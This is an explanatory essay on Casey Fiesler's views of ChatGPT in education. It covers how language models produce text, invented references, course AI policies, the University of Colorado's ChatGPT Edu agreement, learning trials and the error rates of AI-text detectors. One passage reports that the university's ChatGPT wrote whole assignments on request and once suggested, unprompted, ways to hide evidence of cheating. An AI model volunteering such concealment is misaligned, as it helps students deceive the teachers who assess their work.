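# Casey Fiesler on ChatGPT and Generative AI in Education

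## Who Casey Fiesler is and how she explains ChatGPT

Casey Fiesler is an American information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who studies the ethics and law of technology. Since early 2023 she has commented often on ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and on what students and teachers should do about it. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or other material on request. Schools had little time to prepare. Vanderveen reported in *CU Boulder faculty express concerns about ChatGPT on campus* (2023) that school systems in New York City and Seattle soon blocked it on their networks, while CU Boulder held panels and a faculty assembly but announced no new policy.

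Fiesler took the technology seriously. In CU Boulder Today's *5 burning questions about ChatGPT, answered by humans* (2023), she compared the moment to the early days of widespread internet use. But her opinions on cheating, detection software and what to teach all rest on a fairly modest account of how ChatGPT produces a sentence.

### Career and public teaching

Fiesler has a law degree from Vanderbilt and a doctorate from Georgia Tech in human-centered computing, the study of computing through the people who use it. According to her curriculum vitae (Fiesler, 2024), she came to Boulder in 2015 as a member of the founding faculty of the Department of Information Science. She became an associate professor in 2022 and by late 2025 also held an endowed chair. On her website, she describes research on online communities, how people interact with computers, and the law and ethics of technology,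 sometimes in combination.

Fiesler does much of her teaching outside the university. She posted her first TikTok video in November 2020 after a YouTube commenter suggested the platform, though she expected little from it. Within months, one video about a Wall Street Journal investigation of TikTok's algorithm had 1.3 million views, according to CU Boulder's *TikTok Ethics* (2022). She has since performed stand-up comedy, given a keynote to librarians and a summer-camp talk to school pupils, and done interviews with NPR and CNN. In August 2025 she gathered her short videos into an online syllabus, *AI Ethics w/ Professor Casey*. The education blog Curmudgucation recommended her two-to-three-minute explainers in *Follow Casey Fiesler For AI Info* (2026) as clear enough for a layperson.

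Fiesler also posts on Facebook, which puzzles some of her followers. In Bluesky posts from about January 2026, she explained that older people on Facebook may see no other educational material about AI. One of them had recently commented that they had no idea AI could make things up.

### How a language model writes

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Fiesler's fullest early discussion of it is in Radical AI's *ChatGPT Limitations*, an early 2023 podcast episode with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender explained that training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. The network predicts the next word in a piece of text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the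 parameters according to how wrong the prediction was. This process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Sofia Serrano, a computer scientist interviewed for UW News' *UW researchers answer common questions about language models like ChatGPT* (2024), summarized this as "a next-word predictor".

To write, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In the example from *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), "Paris" gets a higher probability than "Berlin" after a question about the capital of France. The software does not always pick the most probable word. Fiesler's colleague Daniel Acuña told CU Boulder Today that ChatGPT predicts "with some randomness factored in", so the same question can get different answers.

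In symbols, the probability of a sentence of n words is

P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1),

where each factor is the chance of one word given all the words before it. Fiesler, in *The Librarian's Dividend*, the keynote she gave to a librarians' conference in Denver in November 2025, defined a large language model in nearly these terms, as "a probability distribution over sequences of words in its training data". The last four words need a gloss. The model learns its probabilities from the training data, but it also assigns them to sentences that nobody has ever written. That is why it can put Kermit the Frog into a Star Wars story, and why it can state a falsehood that no source contains.

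Fiesler gave her own short explanation of ChatGPT in late 2023, in a faculty discussion that the university published as *Questions about A.I.?*. She said it is "closer to being a fancy autocomplete than it is a search engine". She called this "an intense simplification", but used it to set expectations, because people who know that ChatGPT works by choosing probable words will not assume that it is always right, or always better at a task than a person.

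Fiesler's best illustration is a statement of purpose that she asked ChatGPT to write. In this letter, a doctoral applicant explains whom they want to work with and why. She told CU Boulder Today that the result for information science, her own field, was "really good". She then asked for the same letter to a biology department and supplied a list of biology professors with her own name added. She said on Radical AI that this letter expressed the applicant's excitement about Fiesler's supposed research on plant genetics.

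She does no such research. But in a letter to biologists, a branch of biology is very likely to follow a professor's name and the words "research on", and the procedure does not include looking up who the professor is. Fiesler's explanation was that a biologist on the list is more probable than a user who is lying about one. Researchers call the result a hallucination, a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. The word can mislead a little because it suggests a malfunction, when the same process produced both letters and the probable words in the accurate one happened to be true.

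### Why she wants people to check the source

Fiesler's complaint about ChatGPT in 2023 was that she could not see where its answers came from. When she asked it to compare cars, it said that the Volkswagen Taos did not come with all-wheel drive. When she asked Google, she could see that an answer came from Volkswagen's own website and decide to believe it. With ChatGPT, she had to search for a source for each claim separately, and sometimes no such search was possible. Fiesler knew of someone who had resorted to contacting companies because ChatGPT's output, if true, could only have come from their internal documents.

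How much ChatGPT's errors matter depends on the task. Fiesler said on Radical AI that an error about Star Trek in fan fiction is "probably fine", but she would not trust factual information from ChatGPT without confirming it elsewhere. Bender went further, arguing that even an accurate chatbot would leave people worse at judging information, because they would stop comparing sources and learning which ones deserve trust.

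### Magic, and the word "AI"

Fiesler often talks about magic when she explains ChatGPT. She argued in *Questions about A.I.?* that people who see ChatGPT as magic cannot tell what it can and cannot do. She takes the idea from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychoanalyst by following simple rules. If a user typed that their mother made them sad, ELIZA asked to hear more about the mother. Weizenbaum observed that ELIZA dazzled people, but that once someone explained its rules in plain language, the "magic crumbles away". Fiesler ended her 2025 keynote with that passage.

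Fiesler conceded on Radical AI that her approach works less well for ChatGPT. People accept that it is fancy autocomplete when told so, but then they watch it do something and find it "much more magical" than autocomplete. Bender attributed this to scale, because nobody has lived experience of what patterns in that much text can yield. I think this is the weak point of the approach, and Fiesler saw it early.

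ChatGPT, unlike ELIZA, has no short list of rules to unmask.

Misplaced wonder at AI has practical effects. In CU Boulder's *#Chatterbots* (2024), Fiesler passed on accounts from people whose employers felt they had to add AI as fast as possible, "even if it doesn't make sense". In a post from about January 2026, she was exasperated that many people seemed to think generative AI could work out exactly what a face looks like under a mask. As with the plant-genetics letter, AI can produce something plausible, but the picture holds no evidence about the hidden face.

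She wants more precise language for the same reason. By late 2023 she thought people used "AI" so broadly that it "barely has any meaning anymore", since it covered ChatGPT, the system that orders a Facebook feed and much else. Her keynote slides distinguish machine learning, which finds patterns in training data and uses them to make predictions, from generative AI, which uses such data to generate something new. The distinction stops people from judging one system by another's reputation. On Radical AI, she agreed that AI had greatly helped doctors with certain kinds of imaging and diagnosis, but denied that a chatbot passing a medical licensing exam brought robot doctors any closer.

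### How the autocomplete comparison has aged

Even in 2023, the comparison left out part of the training. Bender explained on the same podcast that human raters had scored ChatGPT's answers and that OpenAI had used the scores to train it further, so that it predicted words people would rate well. Lewandowski (2026), a German researcher on search engines, outlines three stages of current training in his lecture slides: general training on continuing text, then learning from human feedback, then training for a specific purpose such as answering questions. The system still picks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the later training has changed the probabilities, so they no longer simply mirror the text that people happened to write. Lewandowski adds that none of this directly ensures correct answers.

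The bigger problem with the autocomplete comparison is how much the models can now do. By late 2026, language models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody would expect that from the autocomplete on a phone. *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, from the online course The Bullshit Machines, uses the same comparison as Fiesler and asks students how these machines do so many things so well if they are just fancy autocomplete.

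Fiesler's inference holds if read strictly, because she said only that one should not expect the system *always* to be correct or *always* to beat a human. But the comparison is a poor guide to ability, because it gives people a reason to expect mistakes without helping them tell where mistakes will be rare. Her remark to Vanderveen in March 2023 that ChatGPT is "extremely impressive, but it's not intelligence" is also harder to defend now, at least if intelligence means what a system can accomplish and not how it does so. In mathematics and programming, unlike in a letter about plant genetics, software can do the independent check that Fiesler asks for, by verifying a formal proof line by line or running a program against tests.

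Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, argues in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) that generative AI *is* information retrieval, combined with synthesis, and he matches an example of model output to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. In her keynote, Fiesler distinguished search engines, which search for information, from language models, which "generate or make up" information. Shalizi has a point, since "make up" understates how much of the output derives from what people wrote. But retrieval in his sense doesn't provide references, so a reader who receives a blend of a thousand documents still cannot open any of them, which was Fiesler's objection.

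Web search answers that objection more directly, because ChatGPT can now search the web and link to pages. What Works' *What Is A Search Engine?* recounts that when the novelist Ann Leckie posted that ChatGPT is not a search engine, the technology journalist Casey Newton called the post "completely false". Newton is right about the product. Fiesler's 2023 statement that there "is no source" described a ChatGPT without search and is out of date wherever an answer carries links. Her 2025 distinction still holds for the language model inside the product, which writes the answer after the search has found the pages.

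The writing step can also go wrong on its own. In April 2026 the AI company Oumi published a test of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. It found that 39% of them answered the question correctly and were fully supported by the sources they cited. Of the individual claims in the summaries, 67% were supported by the cited sources. Oumi counts the remaining third as hallucinations, which is a loose use of the word, because a claim can be true even if the linked page doesn't support it. But a student still can't confirm such a claim by following the link. Oumi also found that Gemini 3, Google's newer model, was more accurate than Gemini 2, but a smaller share of its answers were both correct and fully supported.

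Web search can even make an invented reference look real, as the librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar creates a stub record when it finds a reference that it cannot match to a document, so a nonexistent work can collect citations. A model that searches the web to check the reference may then find pages that cite it and treat the work as real. In a 2026 library guide, Tay mentions a machine-learning book that its publisher retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references.

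In early 2023, Bender was already collecting reports from archivists and medical librarians whom people had asked to find things ChatGPT had told them about. Three years later, a librarian told Roth (2026) that invented references had become harder to spot because they look more plausible. How often ChatGPT invents references varies a great deal by subject. *New sources of inaccuracy* (August 2025) cites a test on scientific topics with broad consensus in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented, as well as research suggesting that even the best tools never get to zero. A low rate is better, but someone who has found fifty sound references in a row is unlikely to look up the next one.

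Fiesler has kept the core of her explanation but changed its wording. In her 2025 keynote, she described language models as "statistically probable and linguistically fluent, not verifiably accurate", which is better than calling them autocomplete because it involves no prediction about how capable they will become. In April 2026 she was still teaching undergraduates how generative AI works so that they would understand its limits, and she told CU Boulder's *Spotlight* (2026) that most people do not understand those limits well, "including many who are actively making decisions about AI". She has also turned her rule about sources into a classroom routine. Students who take information from a language model must cite it, she wrote in early 2026, but because they must also verify it, they will usually have something else to cite as well.

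## When students should use ChatGPT and when they should not

Fiesler thinks whether students should use ChatGPT depends on what the teacher is trying to teach. In the faculty discussion that CU Boulder published in late 2023, she said that no teacher would stop students from using spell check unless they were taking a spelling test. The difficulty with generative AI is that "sometimes it's a spelling test, and sometimes it's not", and students often cannot tell which from the assignment sheet.

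The teacher has to decide which tasks test the skill being taught, tell students not to use ChatGPT for those, and explain why the skill is worth having. A statistics teacher might let students use ChatGPT to tidy the English in a report but not to choose the statistical method, while a writing teacher might do the reverse. The explanation matters because a student who sees no point in learning to spell has little reason to turn off spell check at home. Fiesler also spoke of teaching students to spell before letting them use spell check. Similarly, a teacher can forbid AI in September and allow it in November, once students have learned the skill.

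Teachers who don't discuss AI with students shouldn't expect them to ask about it. Söken (2026), in *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI*, reports that students keep quiet about using AI because a question can sound like a confession. One student recalled that people used it "on the down low" in case a teacher called it cheating. Rick Stevens, a media scholar who took part in the 2023 discussion with Fiesler, lets students declare that they will use AI on a research project. He grades those students by a different rubric, which requires them to know the literature well enough to notice the tool's mistakes.

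The comparison to spell check is imperfect because spell check does one job, whereas ChatGPT can choose the topic, summarize the reading, arrange the argument and write the sentences. A student who asks it for "just an outline" may have handed over most of the thinking. A teacher who assigns an essay therefore usually has to decide which parts of the work it is meant to test, and this is harder than approving or forbidding a tool.

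### One assignment, worked through

In February 2023, Fiesler suggested to CU Boulder Today that students generate the first draft of an essay with AI and then criticize it. In March, she told Vanderveen that instructors who worried about ChatGPT should use it to do their own assignment, see what happens, and think about how to modify the task.

Suppose a teacher assigns a first-year class a thousand-word essay on whether researchers need consent to study public social media posts, and gives the same instructions to a chatbot. In 2023 the chatbot might have written a fluent but vague essay with an invented reference or two. A 2026 model would probably write a well-organized essay that cites real references and presents both sides fairly, and it might well earn a good grade.

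The teacher has learned that a student could do this assignment without learning anything from the course. Oregon State University advises its instructors to draft the assignment and grading rubric, test them with AI, look at how it succeeds, and revise. This is better than adjusting the wording until the chatbot fails, because the next model may succeed. The aim is an assignment that nobody can do well without engaging with the subject's ideas, whether or not AI can produce an answer.

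In the consent essay, the skill might be weighing a particular person's privacy against the value of a particular study. The teacher could hand out ten posts from a support forum and have students write in class, without devices, about which ones they would quote. Students could then develop their notes into an essay at home, with AI if they like. Afterward, each could have a short conversation with the teacher, who changes one fact of the case. Like a spelling test, the class writing and the conversation check the skill itself, and the teacher can tell students that the essay at home does not. Fiesler's first suggestion still works in this form, though it is now more useful for identifying which work needs supervision than for finding tasks that AI cannot do.

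Her second suggestion, that students ask what ChatGPT got right, what it got wrong and where its arguments fell short, works less well now. A student could look up the invented reference in the 2023 draft, fail to find it and learn something memorable about language models. But the same student may find nothing wrong with a 2026 draft and conclude that the machine is reliable, which is nearly the opposite of what the exercise was meant to teach.

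The remaining faults are harder to see. The consent essay might cite a real article that does not quite support its claim, or use "public" as though it meant the same thing in a support forum and on a politician's page. Drexel University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and Teaching* points out that experts recognize AI's inaccuracies more easily than novices, and first-year students are novices. Students can also ask a second chatbot for the critique.

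The exercise can still teach students a good deal about argument if the teacher runs it differently. Students could write down their own position before they see the draft, or the class could criticize the same draft together after the teacher has found its weak points, as in an ordinary seminar on a flawed article. Where the arguments fall short is still the most useful question, because an essay can be free of factual errors and still be badly argued.

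### The case for a ban

Two of Fiesler's colleagues at Boulder, the computer scientist Jed Brown and the political scientist Scott Ritner, prohibit AI in their courses, largely because they want students to engage critically with the material themselves. *University of Colorado Boulder signs $2 million deal with OpenAI* (Montgomery, 2026) quotes Ritner as saying that he would never ban students from the library but would ban AI "so long as I'm allowed to".

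The argument is that instructors assign coursework, such as an undergraduate essay on consent, for what students must read, discard and work out to write it, not because anyone needs another essay. A tool that supplies the essay therefore removes the reason for assigning it. Workplaces are different because an employer usually does want the document.

Critics of AI also object to letting students use it on the condition that they check the output. Aaron Gluck, a doctoral student in computer science at Boulder, told Montgomery that people who give a task to a language model shift their effort from doing it to verifying the result. Students may lack the expertise to verify it, and may gain a false sense of their own ability. This is a serious objection to Fiesler's draft-and-critique assignment, which asks for judgment that students normally acquire by writing drafts.

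It is also hard to limit students to partial use of ChatGPT. The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026) records an April 2026 meeting at which the film scholar Jonathan Lack described testing the university's own version of ChatGPT with different prompts. It wrote entire assignments without objection and once suggested, unprompted, ways to hide the evidence of cheating. A student who opens it for help with a paragraph can easily have it write the whole paper. A complete ban at least gives students a clear rule, although Brown admits that he has no way to enforce his.

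This is consistent with the spell-check rule. Fiesler leaves it to educators to decide what counts as the spelling test, and Brown and Ritner have in effect decided that the whole course does. The real disagreement is over how much of a course should count as the test. The rule leaves that open, though it does establish who decides and what they owe their students. The answer could reasonably differ between a first-year seminar and an advanced programming course.

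Teachers who want to protect much of their students' work from AI can do more than add a sentence to the syllabus. Bruff's *Avoiding AI* lists appealing to students' wish to learn, using alternative grading schemes, securing final assessments and moving work into the classroom. The last two resemble the revisions to the consent essay, so a teacher who bans AI and one who follows Fiesler's advice may teach fairly similar courses.

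School-district bans take the decision away from individual teachers. Years after the early blocks in New York City and Seattle, Boulder Valley School District blocked ChatGPT for students on its networks and on school devices. Montgomery reports that the district acted on safety concerns, which have little to do with essays and carry more weight for children than for undergraduates. A network block does little to keep students from using ChatGPT on homework, since it doesn't reach their own phones at home. In *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy' as colleges scramble*, Gecker (2025) describes a move away from early prohibitions by September 2025. She also found high school and college educators who said that assigning writing outside class was like asking students to cheat.

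### The university's ChatGPT agreement

The argument over bans became more pressing in February 2026, when the University of Colorado signed a three-year agreement, renewable annually, to give everyone at the university access to ChatGPT Edu, the version that OpenAI licenses to universities. Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026) put the cost at $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users on four campuses. The central system office pays for the first year, after which each campus decides how many licenses to fund. Fiesler does not appear to have commented publicly on the agreement.

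The university's main reason for the agreement was equal access. A student who can afford a subscription gets more from ChatGPT than one on the free plan, which, according to Montgomery, allowed ten messages every five hours before switching to a smaller model. Ann Stevens, the provost at Boulder, also pointed out in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026) that more than 28,000 people on campus had already registered ChatGPT accounts with their university addresses, often without the data protections the university would want. Under the agreement, she wrote, OpenAI does not train its models on users' conversations, and the university's IT staff cannot monitor those conversations.

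Another official, Denver campus chancellor Kenneth Christensen, said in CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout* that AI was part of the workforce and would be part of students' lives for a long time. The agreement formally leaves Fiesler's rule intact, because CU Boulder tells instructors that they may allow, limit or prohibit AI and should state their expectations in the syllabus.

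Ritner doubts that this authority means much in practice. If he announces a ban, a student can reply that the university itself provides the tool. The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* likewise calls the agreement a de facto endorsement that syllabus statements cannot overcome. This objection has some merit, but the university also provides calculators and library databases that teachers exclude from exams. The student's reply is weaker when the teacher has already explained the reason for the ban.

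Much of the anger concerned how the university made the decision. Gluck and others who work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that includes language models, wrote a dissent letter objecting to the lack of consultation with campus experts. The letter had over 450 signatures in early March and later more than 700, according to GovTech's *CU Boulder Community Raises Concerns Over ChatGPT Edu Deal*. Bucket List Community News summarizes the letter's concerns as privacy, academic integrity, misuse by instructors and the harm to education from normalizing corporate AI tools. Stevens acknowledged that the university had not broadly consulted faculty, staff and students before finalizing the contract.

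Faculty and staff received access on March 31, but after opposition, the university postponed student access until at least August 14 at the request of the system's Faculty Council, as reported in Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026). A contract amendment in March changed the section on student data. Faith Boninger, an education researcher who studies such contracts, told the April meeting that the new wording achieved much the same as the old, and that the university had no real control over what OpenAI did with the data.

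Lori Emerson, a media scholar, also challenged the equity argument, telling the meeting that some students would still pay $200 a month for a more capable version than the one the university supplied. Joshua Nunziato, of the business school, supports AI in teaching and encourages his students to use it under detailed guidelines, but he too said ChatGPT Edu was not a frontier model. The agreement may still help students who can't afford a subscription, but it narrows the gap between students less than the word "equal" implies.

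Of the faculty comments gathered before the meeting, 82% raised major issues with the contract. People with strong feelings tend to answer such surveys, so the figure is a poor estimate of overall faculty opinion. Another survey in late April drew 207 faculty responses, and the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Responses to Open AI survey* (2026) again found them broadly skeptical. The Assembly's synthesis recommended against renewing the contract and proposed spending the money on training teachers and on frontier models for courses whose instructors ask for them. Providing models on request is closer to the spell-check rule than a ban or a universal license, since it starts from what a particular course needs.

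Students received access in the fall, after completing a required training module. Axios' *CU rolls out ChatGPT amid continuing concerns* (2026) reported in August that working groups would collect feedback before the campuses chose how many licenses to fund for the following year.

### What trials have found about learning

Both sides at Boulder make claims about learning, and researchers have begun to test such claims in trials that assign AI at random, so that keener students or teachers don't all end up in one group. The trials described here compare ways of giving students AI, but none tests Fiesler's assignments, and their results conflict.

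*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) comes closest to ordinary chatbot use. Some students could use AI during a learning session, and others were forbidden to. Students without AI improved from 30.6% of questions correct to 56.3%, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. Students with AI did not rate their knowledge any higher, which is some evidence against Gluck's fear of false confidence. But AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of the gain may not be learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also found a benefit among 334 university students preparing for an exam.

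*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result, from a study of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, received an AI assistant for their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 36th. Recorded participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated grade losses were greater among students whose parents had not been to college.

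These numbers support Brown and Ritner less strongly than they appear to, because few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that by the paper's own figures only about 15% did, and some 40% of those had a single session. If those users accounted for the whole fall in grades, their grades would have dropped by about two standard deviations or more on average, which is hardly believable. Bartanen therefore doubts the result, or at least that using the assistant caused it. An official chatbot might have signaled that AI of any kind was welcome, which is what Ritner fears at Boulder, but that is conjecture.

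The trial is more informative about how students use a chatbot when nobody has planned for it. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, classified about 74% of students' requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, 11% as practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% as asking for feedback on the student's own work. Instructors could switch the assistant to a mode that guided students toward an answer instead of supplying it, but only two had that mode on at the end of term.

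Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half the classrooms used the company's Gemini chatbot in about half their lessons for eight weeks. These lessons followed a plan in which the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini in a mode designed to ask questions, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The data were compatible with effects from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be quite small.

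Ghahramani (June 2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that requests for direct solutions fell from 25% of pupils' questions in the first week to 10% in the last. Pupils seem to have learned to use Gemini better, or their teachers to set better tasks. But Google was testing its own product, the comparison classrooms had neither the devices nor the new lesson format, and pupils who were already strong in mathematics gained the most. The trial supports the combination of teacher, lesson and chatbot, but does not show how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

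The evidence most relevant to Fiesler's rule comes from a larger trial in which teachers designed the AI themselves. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, enrolled 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes. With technical support from the researchers, instructors built whatever they thought would help. Some made simulated clients for students to interview, and many made tutors that asked for an attempt before giving an answer. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to start using the AI immediately and others to start a term later, then compared how much each group's results had changed from earlier years.

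Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers weighted each class equally and by 0.32 when they weighted each student equally. Students took these exams without AI, typically on paper under supervision, so the scores are better evidence of learning than Nunziato's observation that his students' work improved when they used AI. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best, and it included no courses built around essays.

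Maryland's instructors could also choose course materials and settings, but most kept the default, so leaving the decision to teachers is evidently not enough. The instructors in the 19-university trial, by contrast, had help and spent time deciding what the AI should and should not do for their students. Following Fiesler's rule takes the same kind of work, which a university still has to do after buying 100,000 licenses.

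## Detecting AI-written work and the risk of false accusations

In February 2023, when many teachers wanted to know how to catch students using ChatGPT, Fiesler thought plagiarism was the wrong thing to focus on. She told CU Boulder Today that she cared more about making sure students who deserve an A get one than about keeping undeserving students from getting one.

A false positive, where a teacher mistakes a student's own writing for AI-written work, can deny a deserving student an A. Missing an essay that ChatGPT wrote gives an A to someone who hasn't earned it. Fiesler's priority of protecting deserving students implies that a detector should let many AI-written essays through rather than flag one honest student, though she was not talking about detection software in 2023.

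Fiesler was more direct in later Bluesky posts, from about January 2026. She wrote that she has no way of proving AI use, that she thinks "false positives are unacceptable" and that she does not want to be "the AI police". She grades the work itself, so invented citations earn a poor grade wherever they came from, and she also talks to the student about them. She did not mention detectors by name, but her view is hard to reconcile with punishing a student because of a detector score. Jonathan Zong, who also teaches information science at Boulder, takes a similar position in CU Boulder's *CMDI AI Syllabus Examples*. He won't actively police AI use, but he holds students responsible for whatever they hand in.

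### What a detector measures

An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. One approach relies on predictability. A language model writes by choosing probable words, so its output should look unsurprising to another language model. The usual measure is perplexity. The software runs the text through a model, records the probability that the model gave to each word, and calculates

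perplexity = P(w1, …, wn)^(−1/n),

where P is the probability of the whole text of n words. If the model gave every word a one-in-five chance, the perplexity is 5. If it gave every word a one-in-fifty chance, the perplexity is 50. A low number counts as a sign of AI. So does low "burstiness", meaning that the sentences vary little, since people tend to mix long sentences with short ones and plain sentences with odd ones. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, describe how detectors combine such markers with predictive modelling to produce a score.

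But people write predictable sentences too, especially if they have a small vocabulary or are following the standard format of a lab report.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors that appear in most recent tests, as classifiers. A classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns separate human writing from AI writing. Pangram's training emphasizes "hard negatives", human texts that are difficult for the program to distinguish from AI writing.

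With either approach, someone has to choose the score at which the software labels a text AI-written. A higher threshold protects honest students but lets more AI text through. Brown University warns its instructors about this trade-off. A developer who shared Fiesler's priority would set the threshold high.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector flags 80 of those along with 1% of the 900 essays that people wrote. Nine of its 89 flags are then wrong, or about 10%. A teacher who hears "1% false positive rate" and concludes that a flag is 99% certain to be right has underestimated the chance of error tenfold. If the detector flags 5% of the human essays, 45 of its 125 flags are wrong, or 36%. If it flags 0.1% of them, about one flag in a hundred is wrong.

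The result also depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted work that really is AI-written. Call the base rate b, the share of AI-written essays that the detector catches t, and the share of human essays that it flags f. Then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + tb].

The table gives this share for a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays.

| Human essays flagged | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
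|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 36% | 6% |
| 1% | 55% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

Bassett and colleagues work through a similar example and conclude that nobody can know how likely a flag is to be right, because nobody knows the base rate in a real class. Some evidence suggests that base rates can be high. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants as primarily AI-written, although the program prohibited AI. The share of essays flagged was presumably lower, since each applicant submitted five, but in a class that used AI this much, most flags would be right.

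This reassures the teacher but does little for an honest student, whose chance of a false flag is f no matter what the rest of the class does. With a 1% false positive rate and 20 assignments a year, a student would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if errors occurred at random. CUNY Graduate Center's *Reflective Practice* repeats an estimate that a 1% rate across 22.35 million first-year college essays would produce 223,500 false flags in a year.

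Detection errors probably aren't random, because detectors respond to style, and a student's style carries over between assignments. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teachers accused her of using AI on three assignments in two classes. She says the work was hers. One teacher's message included a score showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about the music she listens to. Taken literally, that score means she probably wrote the piece herself.

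### Non-native writers and the newer tests

The best-known evidence of bias comes from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors were nearly perfect on the eighth graders' essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61.22% of the TOEFL essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The essays that all seven misclassified had especially low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the eighth graders' essays, the detectors flagged more of them, which suggests that the detectors were largely measuring vocabulary.

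The 61% figure still appears in advice to teachers, but it describes detectors from early 2023. The pattern also doesn't hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

The admissions essays from the public policy program offer a more recent check on bias, because three of the application cycles predate ChatGPT. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from those cycles, and Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive master's program may write better English than many first-year students, so the result may not apply to a freshman writing class. It does suggest that differences in AI use explain most of the gap in 2025, when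 GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones.

Other tests on human writing have also found very low error rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts, but the sample is small enough that a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would still flag none about one time in twenty. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written research paper abstracts. The largest test, in *Frontier models need only one text* by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), used 9,687 human-written documents in English. Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, flagged one. By the same reasoning, Pangram's true error rate on such texts is probably below about 0.03%.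 One of the authors works at Pangram Labs, but the low rate is consistent with the other tests.

That is a large change since 2023, and it makes even the bottom row of the table look pessimistic for the best detectors. It also makes outdated a claim by Bassett and colleagues in January 2026 that asking a language model whether AI wrote a text yields no meaningful evidence. But accuracy depends heavily on the model. In a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misjudged the prose of about 14% of fully human documents. A teacher who pastes an essay into whichever chatbot is open may be using a far worse detector than the best ones.

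A detector with a low false positive rate can still miss a lot of AI-written text. *Large Language Model Turnover* found that Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field, and that the share varied strongly with the version of the model that rewrote them. Pangram does much better when AI writes the whole text, and caught 97% of such documents in the test by Desai and colleagues.

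Detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI-generated and GPTZero labelled human-written. Some students' chances of being accused may therefore depend on which detector their school bought.

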